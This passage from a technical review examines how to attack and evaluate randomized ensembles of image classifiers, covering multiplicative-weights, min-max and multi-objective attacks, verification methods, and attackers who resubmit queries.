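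The full method with exact responses is close to the optimum for digits, although the 30-round bound is too weak to show this. On three digits, an exact best response to equal weights leaves an expected accuracy of 12%. A defender who picks a model uniformly at random therefore keeps at least 12% against any attack, and the best model's accuracy can't be lower than this average. The attack leaves the best model with 16.8% accuracy, which is at most 4.8 points above the true minimum. For two digits, the same argument gives a difference of at most 2.2 points.

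The single-perturbation attacks need larger budgets to match the best-model accuracy of 16.8% on three digits. One exact best response needs a budget of 1.57, about 20% more, and the attack on averaged scores needs 2.1, or 62% more. Attacks on one model still left best-model accuracy at 99% with a budget of 40.

For ImageNet there is no such lower limit, because the responses are only approximate. The 24.2% is a valid measurement of this attack, but a better search could lower it. The full method also takes 6,000 gradient computations per image (30 searches of 40 steps on five networks), compared with 200 for a single response.

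### Why the approximate version does poorly on digits

With approximate best responses, the full method barely improves on the attack on averaged scores for three digits. It reduces the best model's accuracy to 52%, compared with 55%, but leaves expected accuracy slightly higher, at 34.6% compared with 31.4%. A single exact best response does much better on both measures, so the problem is the approximate search for each perturbation.

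One reason is that the relaxation's condition often fails here. Perdomo and Singer chose budgets between the smallest and largest margins so that the attack would be neither impossible nor trivial. On the 30 three-digit images where no single perturbation fools all five models, the relaxation can spread the budget too thinly, as in the example with five models at right angles. That example resembles the experiment because the digit classifiers use largely different pixels, so their weight vectors are close to perpendicular.

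Those 30 images can account for at most 30 of the 52 points, even if best-model accuracy is 100% on every one of them. At least 22 points must come from images among the other 70, where some perturbation fools all the models but the attack failed to find it. For two digits, at least 8 of the 42 points come from such images.

The three-digit loss is not convex, so the search may have stopped at a point that isn't the global minimum. The two-digit loss is convex, but an attack can bring it close to zero and still fail, because a model whose score is barely positive still gives the right answer. The approximate version also uses the smooth loss to update the weights, so a model that narrowly survives loses almost as much weight as one the attack has fooled, and the next round puts little extra emphasis on fooling it. Perdomo and Singer found that smaller steps with more iterations made a negligible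 difference, so a short search is probably not the main cause.

An attacker could reduce these problems by requiring each score to fall slightly below zero and updating the weights with the 0-1 loss. Neither change would help when the relaxation fools no model.

The ImageNet networks were easier to fool at the same time. One approximate response fooled all five on 64 of the 100 images, so the relaxation's condition held on at least those 64.

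### Searching for one perturbation that fools every model

Some attacks use changing weights to look for a single perturbation that fools the whole pool. It makes sense to try such an attack first and use multiplicative weights only on the images where it fails.

The min-max attack by Wang and colleagues uses a loss that falls as a model gets closer to being fooled, and tries to minimize the largest of these losses. Each iteration takes one gradient step on the perturbation with the weights on the models fixed, then one on those weights, which moves weight toward the models with the highest remaining loss. The penalty that pulls the weights toward equality also keeps the search stable. The multiplicative weights method also gives more weight to surviving models, but it keeps the perturbation from every round, while the min-max attack keeps only the last one.

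Wang and colleagues tested it on four MNIST networks with an l-infinity budget of 0.2 and compared it with the same attack using equal weights. The table gives each model's accuracy and the all-model success rate, which is the share of images on which one perturbation fools all four models.

| Attack | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Mean accuracy | All-model success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
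| Equal weights | 1.05% | 0.07% | 41.10% | 35.03% | 19.31% | 48.17% |
| Min-max | 2.47% | 0.37% | 7.39% | 5.81% | 4.01% | 90.16% |

With equal weights, the attack fooled models A and B almost every time but often failed on C and D. The min-max attack fooled A and B slightly less often but C and D much more often. The weight on model D rose to 0.45 early and fell to 0.3 once the attack on it stopped improving. By the end, the order of the weights matched the order of the models' accuracies under the equal-weight attack, with C highest and B lowest.

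The min-max attack also lowered mean accuracy, from 19.31% to 4.01%, even though the other attack was designed to work on the average. Here again, average loss is a poor guide to average accuracy.

This is the largest improvement among the four norms tested. Under the l2 norm, all-model success rose from 69.12% to 95.31%, and under l0, which limits the number of altered pixels, it rose from 84.03% to 91.97%. The advantage is greatest at moderate budgets, because neither attack can fool every model with a very small budget and both can with a large one.

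### Attacking without gradients

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Min-Max Optimization without Gradients*, adapt the min-max approach to an attacker who can see the models' loss values but not their gradients. The attacker moves the input a small distance μ in a random direction u and measures how much the loss changes. Averaging over q random directions gives an estimate of the gradient,

(D/(qμ)) · Σ [h(x + μuⱼ) − h(x)] · uⱼ,

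where h is the weighted loss and D is the number of values in the input. The attacker uses this estimate to update the perturbation. It does not need one for the weights, because the gradient with respect to a model's weight is just that model's loss, adjusted for the penalty.

Each estimate uses q random directions and takes q + 1 loss measurements per model. Liu and colleagues prove an error bound with a term proportional to D/q, where D is the number of values in the image, so larger images need more random directions. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values.

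The attacker also needs to measure each model's loss separately. If a randomized ensemble's output does not show which classifier answered a query, the attacker cannot tell which models are surviving and has no direct way to update their weights. This version suits an attacker who can query the models individually, for example because each is also available as a separate service.

### Multi-objective attacks

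Multi-objective optimization treats fooling each model as a separate goal. At each step, the standard method computes every model's gradient and finds the shortest weighted average of them. Unless that average is zero, a small enough step along it raises every model's loss.

This rule tends to favour models with small gradients, whether or not the attack has already fooled them. If two gradients are at right angles and one is seven times as long as the other, the rule gives 98% of the weight to the shorter one.

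*Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2023) reports this for four adversarially trained networks of different designs. EfficientNet's gradients had an average length of 0.98, compared with 4.29 to 7.35 for the others, and it received 53% of the weight. The attack succeeded against EfficientNet on 56.11% of images but against GoogLeNet on only 37.05%.

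The remedy is to check at every step which models are already wrong and penalize any weight on them, so that the attack concentrates on the surviving models. The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using cross-entropy, 100 steps and an l-infinity budget of 8/255. Each cell gives the all-model success rate, then the average success rate over the four networks.

| Weighting | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
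|---|---|---|
| Equal | 28.21% / 48.34% | 55.86% / 72.62% |
| Min-max | 35.75% / 51.56% | 63.70% / 75.44% |
| Standard multi-objective | 25.16% / 44.76% | 58.17% / 73.19% |
| Penalty on fooled models | 38.01% / 51.10% | 64.89% / 75.85% |

On CIFAR-10, the standard multi-objective attack did worse than equal weights. But on four ResNet18 networks with more similar gradients, it succeeded against all four models 32.50% of the time, compared with 28.17% for equal weights. Adding the penalty raised this rate to 41.01%.

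The min-max attack performed fairly close to the new method and had a slightly higher average success rate on CIFAR-10. Bui and colleagues argue that the attack is limited because losses are not comparable across network designs, since one network can have a higher cross-entropy loss than another and still be harder to fool. Across networks, they found no clear relation between cross-entropy loss and attack success, but they found a positive one for the C&W loss, which compares the scores of the correct and wrong labels.

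If this were the main problem, the min-max attack should gain most with the C&W loss, but on CIFAR-10 it gained only 1.16 points over equal weights with that loss, compared with 7.54 points with cross-entropy. Comparable losses are therefore not enough to make the min-max attack work well. An attack that checks directly whether each model is wrong doesn't need comparable losses, and it had the highest all-model success with every loss tested on both data sets.

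### An earlier result in favour of the average loss

An older experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Strength in Numbers*, Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) attacked four CIFAR-10 networks they had adversarially trained together. They compared attacks on the average of the four losses, the largest loss, and the loss of one network chosen at random at each step. Attacking the average loss worked best, slightly better than choosing a network at random and significantly better than attacking the largest loss.

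This is consistent with the results of Wang and colleagues, because the target was an averaging ensemble. A few very wrong networks can make such an ensemble's combined answer wrong, so attacking the most resistant network may waste effort. Grefenstette and colleagues also found that capping each network's loss weakened the attack. This fits an averaging ensemble, whose combined answer can still change when an already fooled network becomes more wrong.

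"Largest loss" can also mean two opposite things. The loss in this experiment is the correct label's score minus the highest other score, so it is negative when a network is wrong. Under this definition, the network with the largest loss is the one that best resists the attack, and the min-max goal is to lower that loss. But if "adversarial loss" means a quantity the attacker raises, the network with the largest loss is already the most wrong, and raising its loss further does little for either goal. It is unclear from the description which version they ran.

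Even under the first reading, the attack would follow only one network's gradient at each step, without the gradual weight changes that Wang and colleagues use for stability. The experiment is good evidence for using the average loss against an averaging ensemble. But the published results include neither the all-model success rate nor each network's accuracy under the three attacks, so they cannot show which attack is best against the best surviving model.

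### Ensemble attacks in 2025 and 2026

Many recent ensemble attacks instead use several known models to make a perturbation intended to transfer to an unknown one. Success against the known models carries over only partly. Bui and colleagues made perturbations on three networks, and their method raised all-model success there from 31.73% with equal weights to 40.97%. On three pools each containing one of those networks and two new ones, the improvement was between 0.1 and 1.65 percentage points.

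*ViT-EnsembleAttack* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives more weight to models that the attack has damaged less. Each model's weight is proportional to (largest loss in the pool / this model's loss)², where a higher loss means more damage. If three models have losses of 8, 4 and 2, their weights are about 5%, 19% and 76%. With equal weights, the attack fooled one of the four known models nearly every time but two of the others less than 80% of the time.

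This reweighting alone raised the attack's average success rate from 70.5% to 78.6% on unknown vision transformers and from 48.1% to 52.6% on unknown convolutional networks. When the attack also used larger steps and randomly altered copies of the known models, reweighting raised the averages only from 98.0% to 98.4% on the transformers and from 88.1% to 88.3% on the convolutional networks.

Cao and colleagues report their attack's success rate on each target model and averages over targets. These rates show which target survives best over the whole test set. In the simplest version of the attack on eight convolutional targets, average accuracy was 20.5%, while the most resistant target kept 38.2%. They do not report how often one perturbation fools all the targets, so their results do not show whether some model survived on each image.

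*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than a hundred transfer attacks and treats ensemble attacks as one of six types. Its standard metric is the success rate on one target model, and its comparison of gradient-based attacks lists this rate for 13 targets along with their average. The average can be high even if one target withstands almost every attack, so it does not directly estimate best-model accuracy.

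## Measuring and reporting the gap

A tester can combine the attacks on average accuracy and on the best surviving model into one procedure that measures both accuracies:

1. Fix the norm, the budget, the draw probabilities and what the attacker knows.
2. Measure each model's accuracy alone, on unaltered inputs and under a strong attack aimed at that model.
3. Run each model on the perturbations made for every other model.
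4. Attack the whole pool for both goals. The expected-loss attack, ARC and the lattice climber target expected accuracy. The min-max attack and multiplicative weights target best-model accuracy.
5. For each input, collect every perturbation from steps 2 to 4 and record which models it fools.
6. From this record, find the perturbation that leaves the lowest expected accuracy on each input, and use a linear program to find the mix that leaves the lowest best-model accuracy.
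7. Report expected accuracy, best-model accuracy and the gap under each of these two attacks, together with the draw probabilities, the norm and the budget.

The attacker in step 1 should know the draw probabilities. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues accept a secret as part of a defence only if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. A fresh random draw meets both conditions, but fixed draw probabilities fail the second because an attacker can estimate them from how often the system returns each answer.

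Step 3 shows how far perturbations transfer and gives an early upper limit on expected accuracy. That limit can be far too high, as results from the ARC attack on the DVERGE pool showed, so step 3 cannot replace an attack on the whole pool.

In step 6, the tester chooses the strongest result separately for each input, as Carlini and colleagues recommend for all defences. Suppose one attack defeats a system on the first of two images and another defeats it on the second. Each attack alone leaves 50% accuracy, but an attacker who runs both and keeps the better result for each image leaves 0%. Carlini and colleagues observe that the strongest single attack often comes very close to this combined figure. Relying on this is risky for randomized ensembles, because the strongest attack differs from pool to pool. The table gives expected accuracy for some of the CIFAR-10 pools that Gnecco Heredia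 and colleagues tested, with an l-infinity budget of 0.03. ADP trains models to favour different wrong labels, and GAL trains them to have gradients that point in different directions.

| Pool | Expected-loss attack | ARC | Lattice climber |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 models, DVERGE | 39.2% | 5.8% | 1.9% |
| 3 models, ADP | 0.4% | 5.2% | 1.8% |
| 3 models, GAL | 14.5% | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| 8 models, GAL | 3.9% | 11.7% | 15.9% |
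| 5 models, adversarial training | 47.2% | 49.2% | 42.7% |

The GAL pool of three looks more robust than the GAL pool of eight under the expected-loss attack, but less robust under the lattice climber. The lowest figure in each row is an upper bound on expected accuracy, 0.9% for the pool of three and 3.9% for the pool of eight, so neither pool is robust. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) also uses a combination of attacks, and compares greedily assembled sets of them with AutoAttack.

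The gap is the best-model accuracy minus the expected accuracy, both measured under the same attack. In the earlier example with three models and two perturbations, always using perturbation a gives a best-model accuracy of 1 and an expected accuracy of 1/3, so the gap is 2/3. Under the equal mix of a and b, both accuracies are 1/2, so the gap is zero. Subtracting the lowest expected accuracy (1/3) from the lowest best-model accuracy (1/2) gives 1/6, which is not the gap under either attack.

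### Exact and sampled averages

For a finite pool, the tester can calculate the exact expected accuracy on a perturbed input by running every model on it once and adding up the draw probabilities of those that classify it correctly. Drawing one model per image instead only adds noise. If the true value is 1/2 on each of 1,000 images, one draw per image gives a result with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, while the sum always gives 50%.

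The choice of test images still causes sampling error. Perdomo and Singer used 100 images, so their best-model accuracy of 24.2% on ImageNet has a standard error of up to about 4 points as an estimate for similar images. Comparisons between attacks on the same 100 images are usually more reliable, because the mix of easy and hard images is the same for every attack.

Exact results are sometimes possible even when the number of random outcomes is huge. The defence by Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues answers each query with a random subset of its classifiers. For example, there are 2,118,760 ways to draw 5 classifiers from 50. But if the five choose between two labels by majority vote, the tester only needs to run each of the 50 classifiers once and count how many are wrong. If 20 are wrong, the standard formula for drawing without replacement gives an error rate of 31%.

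Sampling is unavoidable when the randomness is continuous. In *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2023) add Gaussian noise to one layer of a network, so there are infinitely many possible classifiers. They take 100 draws per input and return the most common answer. The extra draws add about 2% to the computation, because only the last layers have to run again. If a system like this answered with a single draw instead, an estimate of its accuracy on one input from 100 draws would have a standard error of up to 5 percentage points.

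The sampling error in estimated accuracy grows when an attacker searches through many perturbations. Suppose 1,000 perturbations all leave a true accuracy of 50%, and the tester estimates each one from 100 separate draws. The lowest estimate will be about 34% by chance alone. The tester should choose the perturbation with one set of draws and then measure its effect with new draws.

Best-model accuracy is not very useful when the randomness is continuous. If a perturbation fools 95% of possible draws, at least one of 100 sampled classifiers will still be correct 99.4% of the time. The result then depends mostly on how many classifiers the tester samples.

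### The order of averaging

Best-model accuracy over several inputs depends on whether the tester averages over the inputs before or after choosing the best model. Suppose there are two inputs and two models, and the perturbation for each input fools a different model.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 100% |

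Choosing the better model on each input and then averaging gives 100%. Averaging each model over the inputs and then choosing the better one gives 50%. With N inputs, and Aᵢ(x) for model i's accuracy on the attacked input x, the two formulas are

input by input: (1/N) · Σₓ maxᵢ Aᵢ(x)

whole test set: maxᵢ (1/N) · Σₓ Aᵢ(x).

Perdomo and Singer use the input-by-input formula, and Gross and colleagues use the whole-test-set formula, which they write in terms of error.

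Expected accuracy under a uniform draw is 50% here whichever order the tester uses, because it involves only averages. The gap is therefore 50 points with Perdomo and Singer's formula and zero with Gross and colleagues' formula. Readers need to know which formula the tester used to interpret a reported gap.

The linear program in step 6 also depends on this choice. The tester solves a small program for each input to get the input-by-input figure, but the whole-test-set figure needs a single program covering all inputs, because the attacker may accept a worse result on one input to lower the accuracy of a model that does well on the others.

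### The link to all-model success

With a single perturbation per input, best-model accuracy is 0 where the perturbation fools every model and 1 elsewhere. Averaging over the inputs gives

input-by-input best-model accuracy = 1 − all-model success rate.

Expected accuracy under a uniform draw is 1 minus the attack's average success rate across the models. The gap is this average minus the all-model success rate. Readers can calculate it from any paper that reports both rates for the same inputs.

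In their MNIST experiment, Wang and colleagues compared equal weights with the min-max attack on four networks and gave enough detail to calculate the gap both ways.

| | Equal weights | Min-max |
|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy, uniform draw | 19.31% | 4.01% |
| Best-model accuracy, input by input | 51.83% | 9.84% |
| Gap, input by input | 32.52 points | 5.83 points |
| Best-model accuracy, whole test set | 41.10% | 7.39% |
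| Gap, whole test set | 21.79 points | 3.38 points |

Under equal weights, the two best-model figures differ by 10.73 percentage points. This difference is the share of images that model C, the most accurate model overall under attack, got wrong but at least one other model got right.

If the attack is randomized, 1 minus the all-model success rate is only an upper limit on best-model accuracy, not equal to it. In the three-model example, neither perturbation fools all three models, so the all-model success rate is zero and the equation gives a best-model accuracy of 100%. An equal mix of the two perturbations lowers the actual best-model accuracy to 50%.

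### Signs of a bad measurement

Accuracy should never rise when the attacker does more work. A rise, like the one in Dbouk and Shanbhag's restart test, means the attack is not keeping the most damaging perturbation it finds for each input. Carlini and colleagues also recommend checking that a larger perturbation budget lowers accuracy, that an iterative attack lowers it more than a single-step attack does, and that doubling the iterations no longer lowers it further.

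Their main check for randomized defences is to fix the randomness and see whether the attack works. For a pool, this means giving one model a draw probability of 1. The attack should then lower accuracy about as much as an ordinary attack on that model does, and if it cannot, the fault is in the attack. Once it does, the tester can gradually restore the other models' probabilities and check that the attack's success rate begins to fall.

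The expected-loss attack passes this test easily because it is ordinary PGD when there is only one model. Fixing the draw can expose faulty code or bad settings, but it cannot show whether the attack fails when the models' gradients point in different directions.

A random search can sometimes reveal this second problem. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random perturbations on about a hundred inputs. In the example with two linear classifiers and a budget of 1, this would quickly have found what the expected-loss attack missed. Random search is less likely to help with images, because a random direction in thousands of dimensions rarely leads toward a decision boundary.

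It is also a bad sign if the draw probabilities were tuned against a weak attack, as they were for Dbouk and Shanbhag's pools. A tester can catch this by repeating the strongest attacks at several draw probabilities, including a probability of 1 for each model in turn. If accuracy is highest when one model answers every query, randomizing has not helped.

The tester should also tune the probabilities on inputs that are not used for the final result. Addepalli and colleagues tuned a related setting, the threshold at which their system declines to answer, on the test set. They kept the comparison fair by doing the same for the methods they compared it with, but they note that a separate validation set could be used in practice.

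Attacks without gradients need extra care because, according to Carlini and colleagues, randomized models are the most common kind on which they fail. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues assume an attacker who uses multi-line search, a method from work on convex classifiers that locates the boundary by binary search. A binary search can go wrong if the same input gets different answers, so some of the extra queries may be needed only because the attack does not allow for randomness. A method designed for random answers might need fewer.

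Gnecco Heredia and colleagues list several randomized defences that stronger attacks later broke, including a leading entry in a 2017 competition and a set of random image transformations that went unbroken for three years. They also note that the RobustBench leaderboard excludes models whose calculations involve randomness. Readers therefore have to judge each paper's own tests of how robust a randomized ensemble is.

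### Why attacks give only upper bounds

True expected accuracy is the lowest value over all allowed perturbations. An attack tries only some of them, so the measured accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. Measured best-model accuracy is also an upper bound, because a mix of the perturbations the tester has found is only one of all the possible mixes.

The gap is zero both when an attack fools no model, which leaves expected and worst-case accuracy at 100%, and when it fools every model on every input, which leaves both at 0%. If a report gives the gap without the two accuracies, readers cannot tell whether the pool resists attack or fails completely.

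The upper bound can be far too high. In *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection*, Amir, Zelazny and colleagues (2022) compared gradient attacks with a verifier, a program that either finds a successful perturbation or proves that none exists. They tested whether one perturbation could fool both networks in a pair, using small networks that classify digits or clothing. Across 108,000 tests, the verifier found such a perturbation in 49,978 and the best of three gradient attacks in 27,703. On digits alone, the figures were 16,826 and 5,574.

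Those attacks were adapted from a simple one-step method and its iterative version, so a more thorough search would probably have missed fewer cases. But the results also show that a weak attack can hide differences between pools. Amir and colleagues score each network by how rarely a perturbation fools both it and another network in its pool. For two pools of digit classifiers, the average scores were 83.1% and 92.5% under the best gradient attack, and 55% and 77% with the verifier. The gradient attack made both pools look better and cut the difference between them from 22 points to about 9.

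### Proving that no attack exists

Gross and colleagues use verification to check whether any randomized attack within the budget can give every classifier in a pool an average error rate of at least α on a data set. If none can, every such attack leaves at least one classifier with an average accuracy above 1 − α, though which one may depend on the attack.

They write the question as a set of constraints. The attacker mixes a fixed number of attacks, k, each of which makes one perturbation to every image. The unknowns are these perturbations and the probabilities p₁ to pₖ of using each attack. The constraints are:

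- Each perturbation stays within the budget, which here limits the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels.
- The probabilities are not negative and add up to 1.
- For every classifier, the sum of pᵢ · ℓᵢⱼ over all attacks i and images j is at least α times the number of images. Here ℓᵢⱼ is 1 if attack i fools that classifier on image j, and 0 otherwise.

Further constraints reproduce each network's calculations layer by layer, so that ℓᵢⱼ has the right value for the chosen perturbation. A solver then either finds values that satisfy all the constraints, which give a working attack, or proves that none exist.

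Gross and colleagues tried two kinds of solver. An SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") works directly with logical conditions combined with arithmetic. An integer-programming solver accepts only linear constraints, although it can require some variables to be whole numbers. The product pᵢ · ℓᵢⱼ is not linear, so they replace it with a new variable c between 0 and 1 that satisfies

p − 2(1 − ℓ) ≤ c ≤ p + 2(1 − ℓ) and c ≤ 2ℓ.

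The first condition forces c to equal p when ℓ is 1, and the second forces c to be 0 when ℓ is 0, so c equals the product of ℓ and p in both cases. A similar method handles the steps in a network that take the larger of two numbers.

### The hardness result and the sizes handled

The problem is NP-hard. Gross and colleagues prove this by starting from a known hard problem, which asks whether a neural network has an input within given limits whose output also lies within given limits. They turn each limit into a classifier that fails exactly when the limit holds, so a perturbation that fools all these classifiers solves the original problem. Even deciding whether one perturbation fools every classifier on a single input is NP-hard, so the difficulty does not come from randomization.

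The experiments were small. Each pool had two or three classifiers that chose between two labels, and each data set had two or four images of between 6 × 6 and 10 × 10 pixels. The time limit was two hours. Of the 29 test problems, integer programming found an attack that reached α in 19, proved in 8 that no such attack existed, and ran out of time in 2. The SMT solver finished only 4 and never proved a pool robust.

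The eight proofs guarantee very little accuracy. Six used α = 1, which an attack reaches only by fooling every classifier on every image, so these proofs show only that the best classifier keeps an accuracy above zero. The other two used α = 0.9 and guarantee an accuracy above 10%. The budgets in these proofs were at most 0.3, while the solver found attacks only at budgets of 50 or more.

One of the proofs with α = 0.9 also doesn't cover every possible mix of attacks, because it limited the attacker to mixing two attacks against three classifiers. Suppose each of three attacks on four images fools two classifiers on all four images and the remaining classifier on three, and that the remaining classifier is different for each attack. An equal mix of the three attacks gives every classifier an error rate of about 91.7%, but any mix of two leaves some classifier with an error rate of at most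 87.5%. A solver limited to two attacks could therefore miss a mix that gives every classifier an error rate of at least 90%. The other proof with α = 0.9 allowed seven attacks, which is more than enough, since an optimal mix needs no more attacks than there are classifiers. With α = 1, a single attack is enough.

Gross and colleagues also searched for the strongest attack instead of one that reaches a given α. They maximized the sum of the classifiers' errors, which minimizes expected accuracy when the classifier is drawn uniformly at random. They note that the resulting attack may not maximize the smallest error. This made no difference in the 19 problems with a successful attack, because in each one the solver found an attack that fooled every classifier on every image.

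The same 19 problems show that testing with attacks on single models can overstate accuracy. An equal mix of the best attacks on each classifier gave a smallest average error of 0.33, and the best of those attacks used alone gave between 0.25 and 0.75. A tester relying on these attacks would have reported a best-model accuracy of at least 25%, when the true figure was zero.

### Verification since 2020

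The joint-failure test by Amir and colleagues gives a simpler way to verify a small pool. For a pool of two, a tester can use the verifier to check, for each input, whether any allowed perturbation fools model 1, whether any fools model 2, and whether any single one fools both. If the two models are equally likely to be drawn and both classify the original input correctly, the results determine the lowest value of both measures.

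| What the attacker can do | Lowest expected accuracy | Lowest best-model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fool both models with one perturbation | 0 | 0 |
| Fool either model, but not both at once | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Fool only one of the models | 1/2 | 1 |
| Fool neither model | 1 | 1 |

The two lowest values differ only when the attacker can fool one model and not the other.

Larger pools need more questions, and a question takes much longer to answer when it covers more networks. In the digit experiments, a question about two networks usually took a few seconds, and about 1% timed out. When Amir and colleagues asked about the combined answer of an averaging ensemble of five networks, 35% of the questions were still unanswered after 24 hours. These networks had a single hidden layer of 30 units.

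Exact verification remains slow for larger networks. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that complete verifiers, which always reach an answer given enough time, still take exponential time. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes incomplete verifiers, which need less computation. An incomplete verifier calculates a lower bound on how far the correct label's score stays ahead of the others, and certifies the input if that bound is positive. If the bound is negative, the input may still be safe, because the approximation may be too loose. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) reduces this problem by combining several verifiers, so that a tighter one can check inputs that a less computationally intensive one failed to certify.

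Certificates for individual models are enough to bound a randomized ensemble's accuracy from below. On each input, expected accuracy is at least the total draw probability of the certified models, because no allowed perturbation fools any of them. If a verifier certifies two of three equally likely models, expected accuracy on that input is at least 2/3 and best-model accuracy is 1. This lower bound and the upper bound from an attack give a range that contains the true value.

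Joint verification can improve the lower bound when the verifier cannot certify any model alone. If it proves that no perturbation fools both model 1 and model 2, every perturbation leaves at least one of them correct, so with three equally likely models, expected accuracy is at least 1/3. Best-model accuracy is at least 1/2, because the accuracies of models 1 and 2 under any mix of perturbations add up to at least 1.

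*CEAR* (2026) verifies ensembles that combine their models' outputs. It uses randomized smoothing, which runs each network on many noisy copies of an input. Calculating the smoothed prediction exactly is not feasible, so CEAR samples the noise and certifies, with high probability, that the ensemble's answer stays the same within a given l2 distance of the input. This certificate covers the combined answer, so it does not bound how often a system that picks one network at random would be wrong.

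*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) shows how to train ensembles of decision trees that can be verified efficiently. Verification is NP-complete for tree ensembles in general, even if each tree makes only one split. With a pool of these verifiable models, a tester could find each one's exact accuracy under attack, although questions about several models at once could still be hard to answer.

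Even an exact proof covers only the inputs the tester has checked. Carlini and colleagues consider this a key limitation of provable methods, since a defender cares mainly about inputs the system has not yet received.

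## When the attacker can try again

Expected accuracy is the chance that a randomized ensemble answers correctly when the attacker submits an altered input once. An attacker who fails can often submit the same input again. If the system draws a new classifier each time, a later one may give the wrong answer.

### From one submission to many

Let s be the share of draws that a perturbation fools. For a pool, this is the total draw probability of the classifiers it fools. If the draws are independent, all k submissions fail with probability (1 − s)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability

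1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

If the ensemble misclassifies an altered input with probability s = 0.2 on each draw, expected accuracy on that input is 80%, but an attacker who submits it ten times succeeds at least once about 89% of the time. Because the same input can fail on one draw and succeed on the next, *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) defines an attacker's success rate over submissions instead of over a set of altered inputs.

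When each query gets a fresh draw, the attacker's chance of succeeding within ten tries rises with s, the chance of succeeding on one, so the best perturbation for one try is also the best for ten. The attacks on expected accuracy still apply, but the tester has to calculate ten-try accuracy for each input before averaging. Suppose expected accuracy over a test set is 80% under attack. If every perturbation fools 20% of draws, accuracy after ten tries is 11%. If the perturbations fool every draw on a fifth of the inputs and no draw on the rest, accuracy stays at 80% however many times the attacker tries.

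A weak classifier that the system rarely draws does much more harm when the attacker can repeat a query. In the CIFAR-10 pool built by boosted adversarial training, the system drew the first model about 90% of the time. That model had 45.66% accuracy under attack, and the second had 0%. On images that the first model still classifies correctly under attack, the attacker can target the second and repeat the query until the system draws it, which happens within ten tries 65% of the time. The pool's accuracy after ten tries is therefore at most about 16%. The first model alone would still have 45.66%, because repeating a query to a fixed model gives the same result.

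Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, measured how repeated tries affect DiffPure, a defence that adds random noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model before classification. Under their attack on CIFAR-10, with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, DiffPure was correct on 42.54% of single tries, but only 22.66% of images were classified correctly on all ten tries. If every image had been equally vulnerable, almost none would have survived all ten, so the failures must be concentrated on some images. Even on unaltered images, accuracy fell from 90.98% on one try to 76.56% when all ten had to be correct.

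*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found errors in the gradient calculations behind earlier tests of DiffPure. Correcting them lowered DiffPure's ten-try accuracy under the same attack from 22.66% to 10.16%.

### When the system draws again

The formula assumes that the system draws a new classifier for every query. The system could instead draw once per session or device, or compute the choice from the input and a secret key, so that the same input always gets the same classifier. This last method violates the usual requirement that the choice not depend on the input, but an attacker without the key cannot predict the choice.

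In the example with three equally likely models, perturbation a fools models 1 and 2, and perturbation b fools only model 3. The table gives the chance of at least one success in two tries. The values in the middle column hold if perturbation a still fools the same models after a tiny change, such as changing one pixel by one level.

| The system draws | a twice | a, then a slightly changed | a, then b |
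|---|---|---|---|
| For every query | 8/9 | 8/9 | 7/9 |
| Once per exact input | 2/3 | 8/9 | 7/9 |
| Once per session or device | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

Tying the draw to the exact input stops only an attacker who resubmits identical copies. A trivial change gives the attacker a new draw.

If the system draws a model once per session or device, repeating a failed perturbation is useless, but trying a different one can work. If a fails, the system must be using model 3, and b will fool it. The attacker therefore wants a short list of perturbations that together fool as many models as possible, rather than the one perturbation that fools the most draws. A perturbation that works keeps working until the next draw, which helps an attacker who needs many successes. An attacker who can freely open new sessions can also repeat a across them, with k counting sessions instead of queries.

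### Fixing the randomness

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls the advantage of repetition the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. In the paper, the attacker resubmits the same input, learns only the label each time, and needs one misclassification to succeed. Each query takes little effort and carries little risk.

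A random defence can be compared with a fixed version that reuses the same random seed for every query. If the random version is right with probability p on some input, it is right N times in a row with probability pᴺ. The fixed version is either always right or always wrong on that input. Averaged over inputs and possible seeds, the two versions are equally accurate on the first try, but with more tries, only the random one becomes less likely to have been right every time. For a particular input, though, an unlucky seed can make the fixed version wrong every time.

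They tested repeated tries on randomized smoothing, which classifies an image by a vote over noisy copies of it. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the results into votes of different sizes. The random version became less accurate than the fixed one as the number of tries grew, even when each vote used 100 copies, as in the original defence.

Lucas and colleagues then ran PGD with full knowledge of the defence against random and fixed versions of three defences:

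- **Randomized smoothing:** the two versions were equally robust once each vote used about five noisy copies.
- **An energy-based model**, which adds noise and then adjusts the image toward the training data: the two versions were almost identical at all four perturbation sizes tested.
- **DiffPure:** the random version kept 88% accuracy and the fixed one 67%. Alternating between two fixed noise patterns gave 83%, and cycling through three matched the random version.

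Lucas and colleagues conclude that the robustness of these defences does not come from randomness, and they recommend avoiding randomness where possible. The first two results support this well, but the third supports it less, because fixing a single seed lowered DiffPure's accuracy by 21 points. A cycle of three noise patterns resembles a pool of three classifiers used in turn, so the result may even support using a small pool. But the 88% was probably far too high, since Kassis and colleagues later reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 48.05% while still judging each attack by a single draw.

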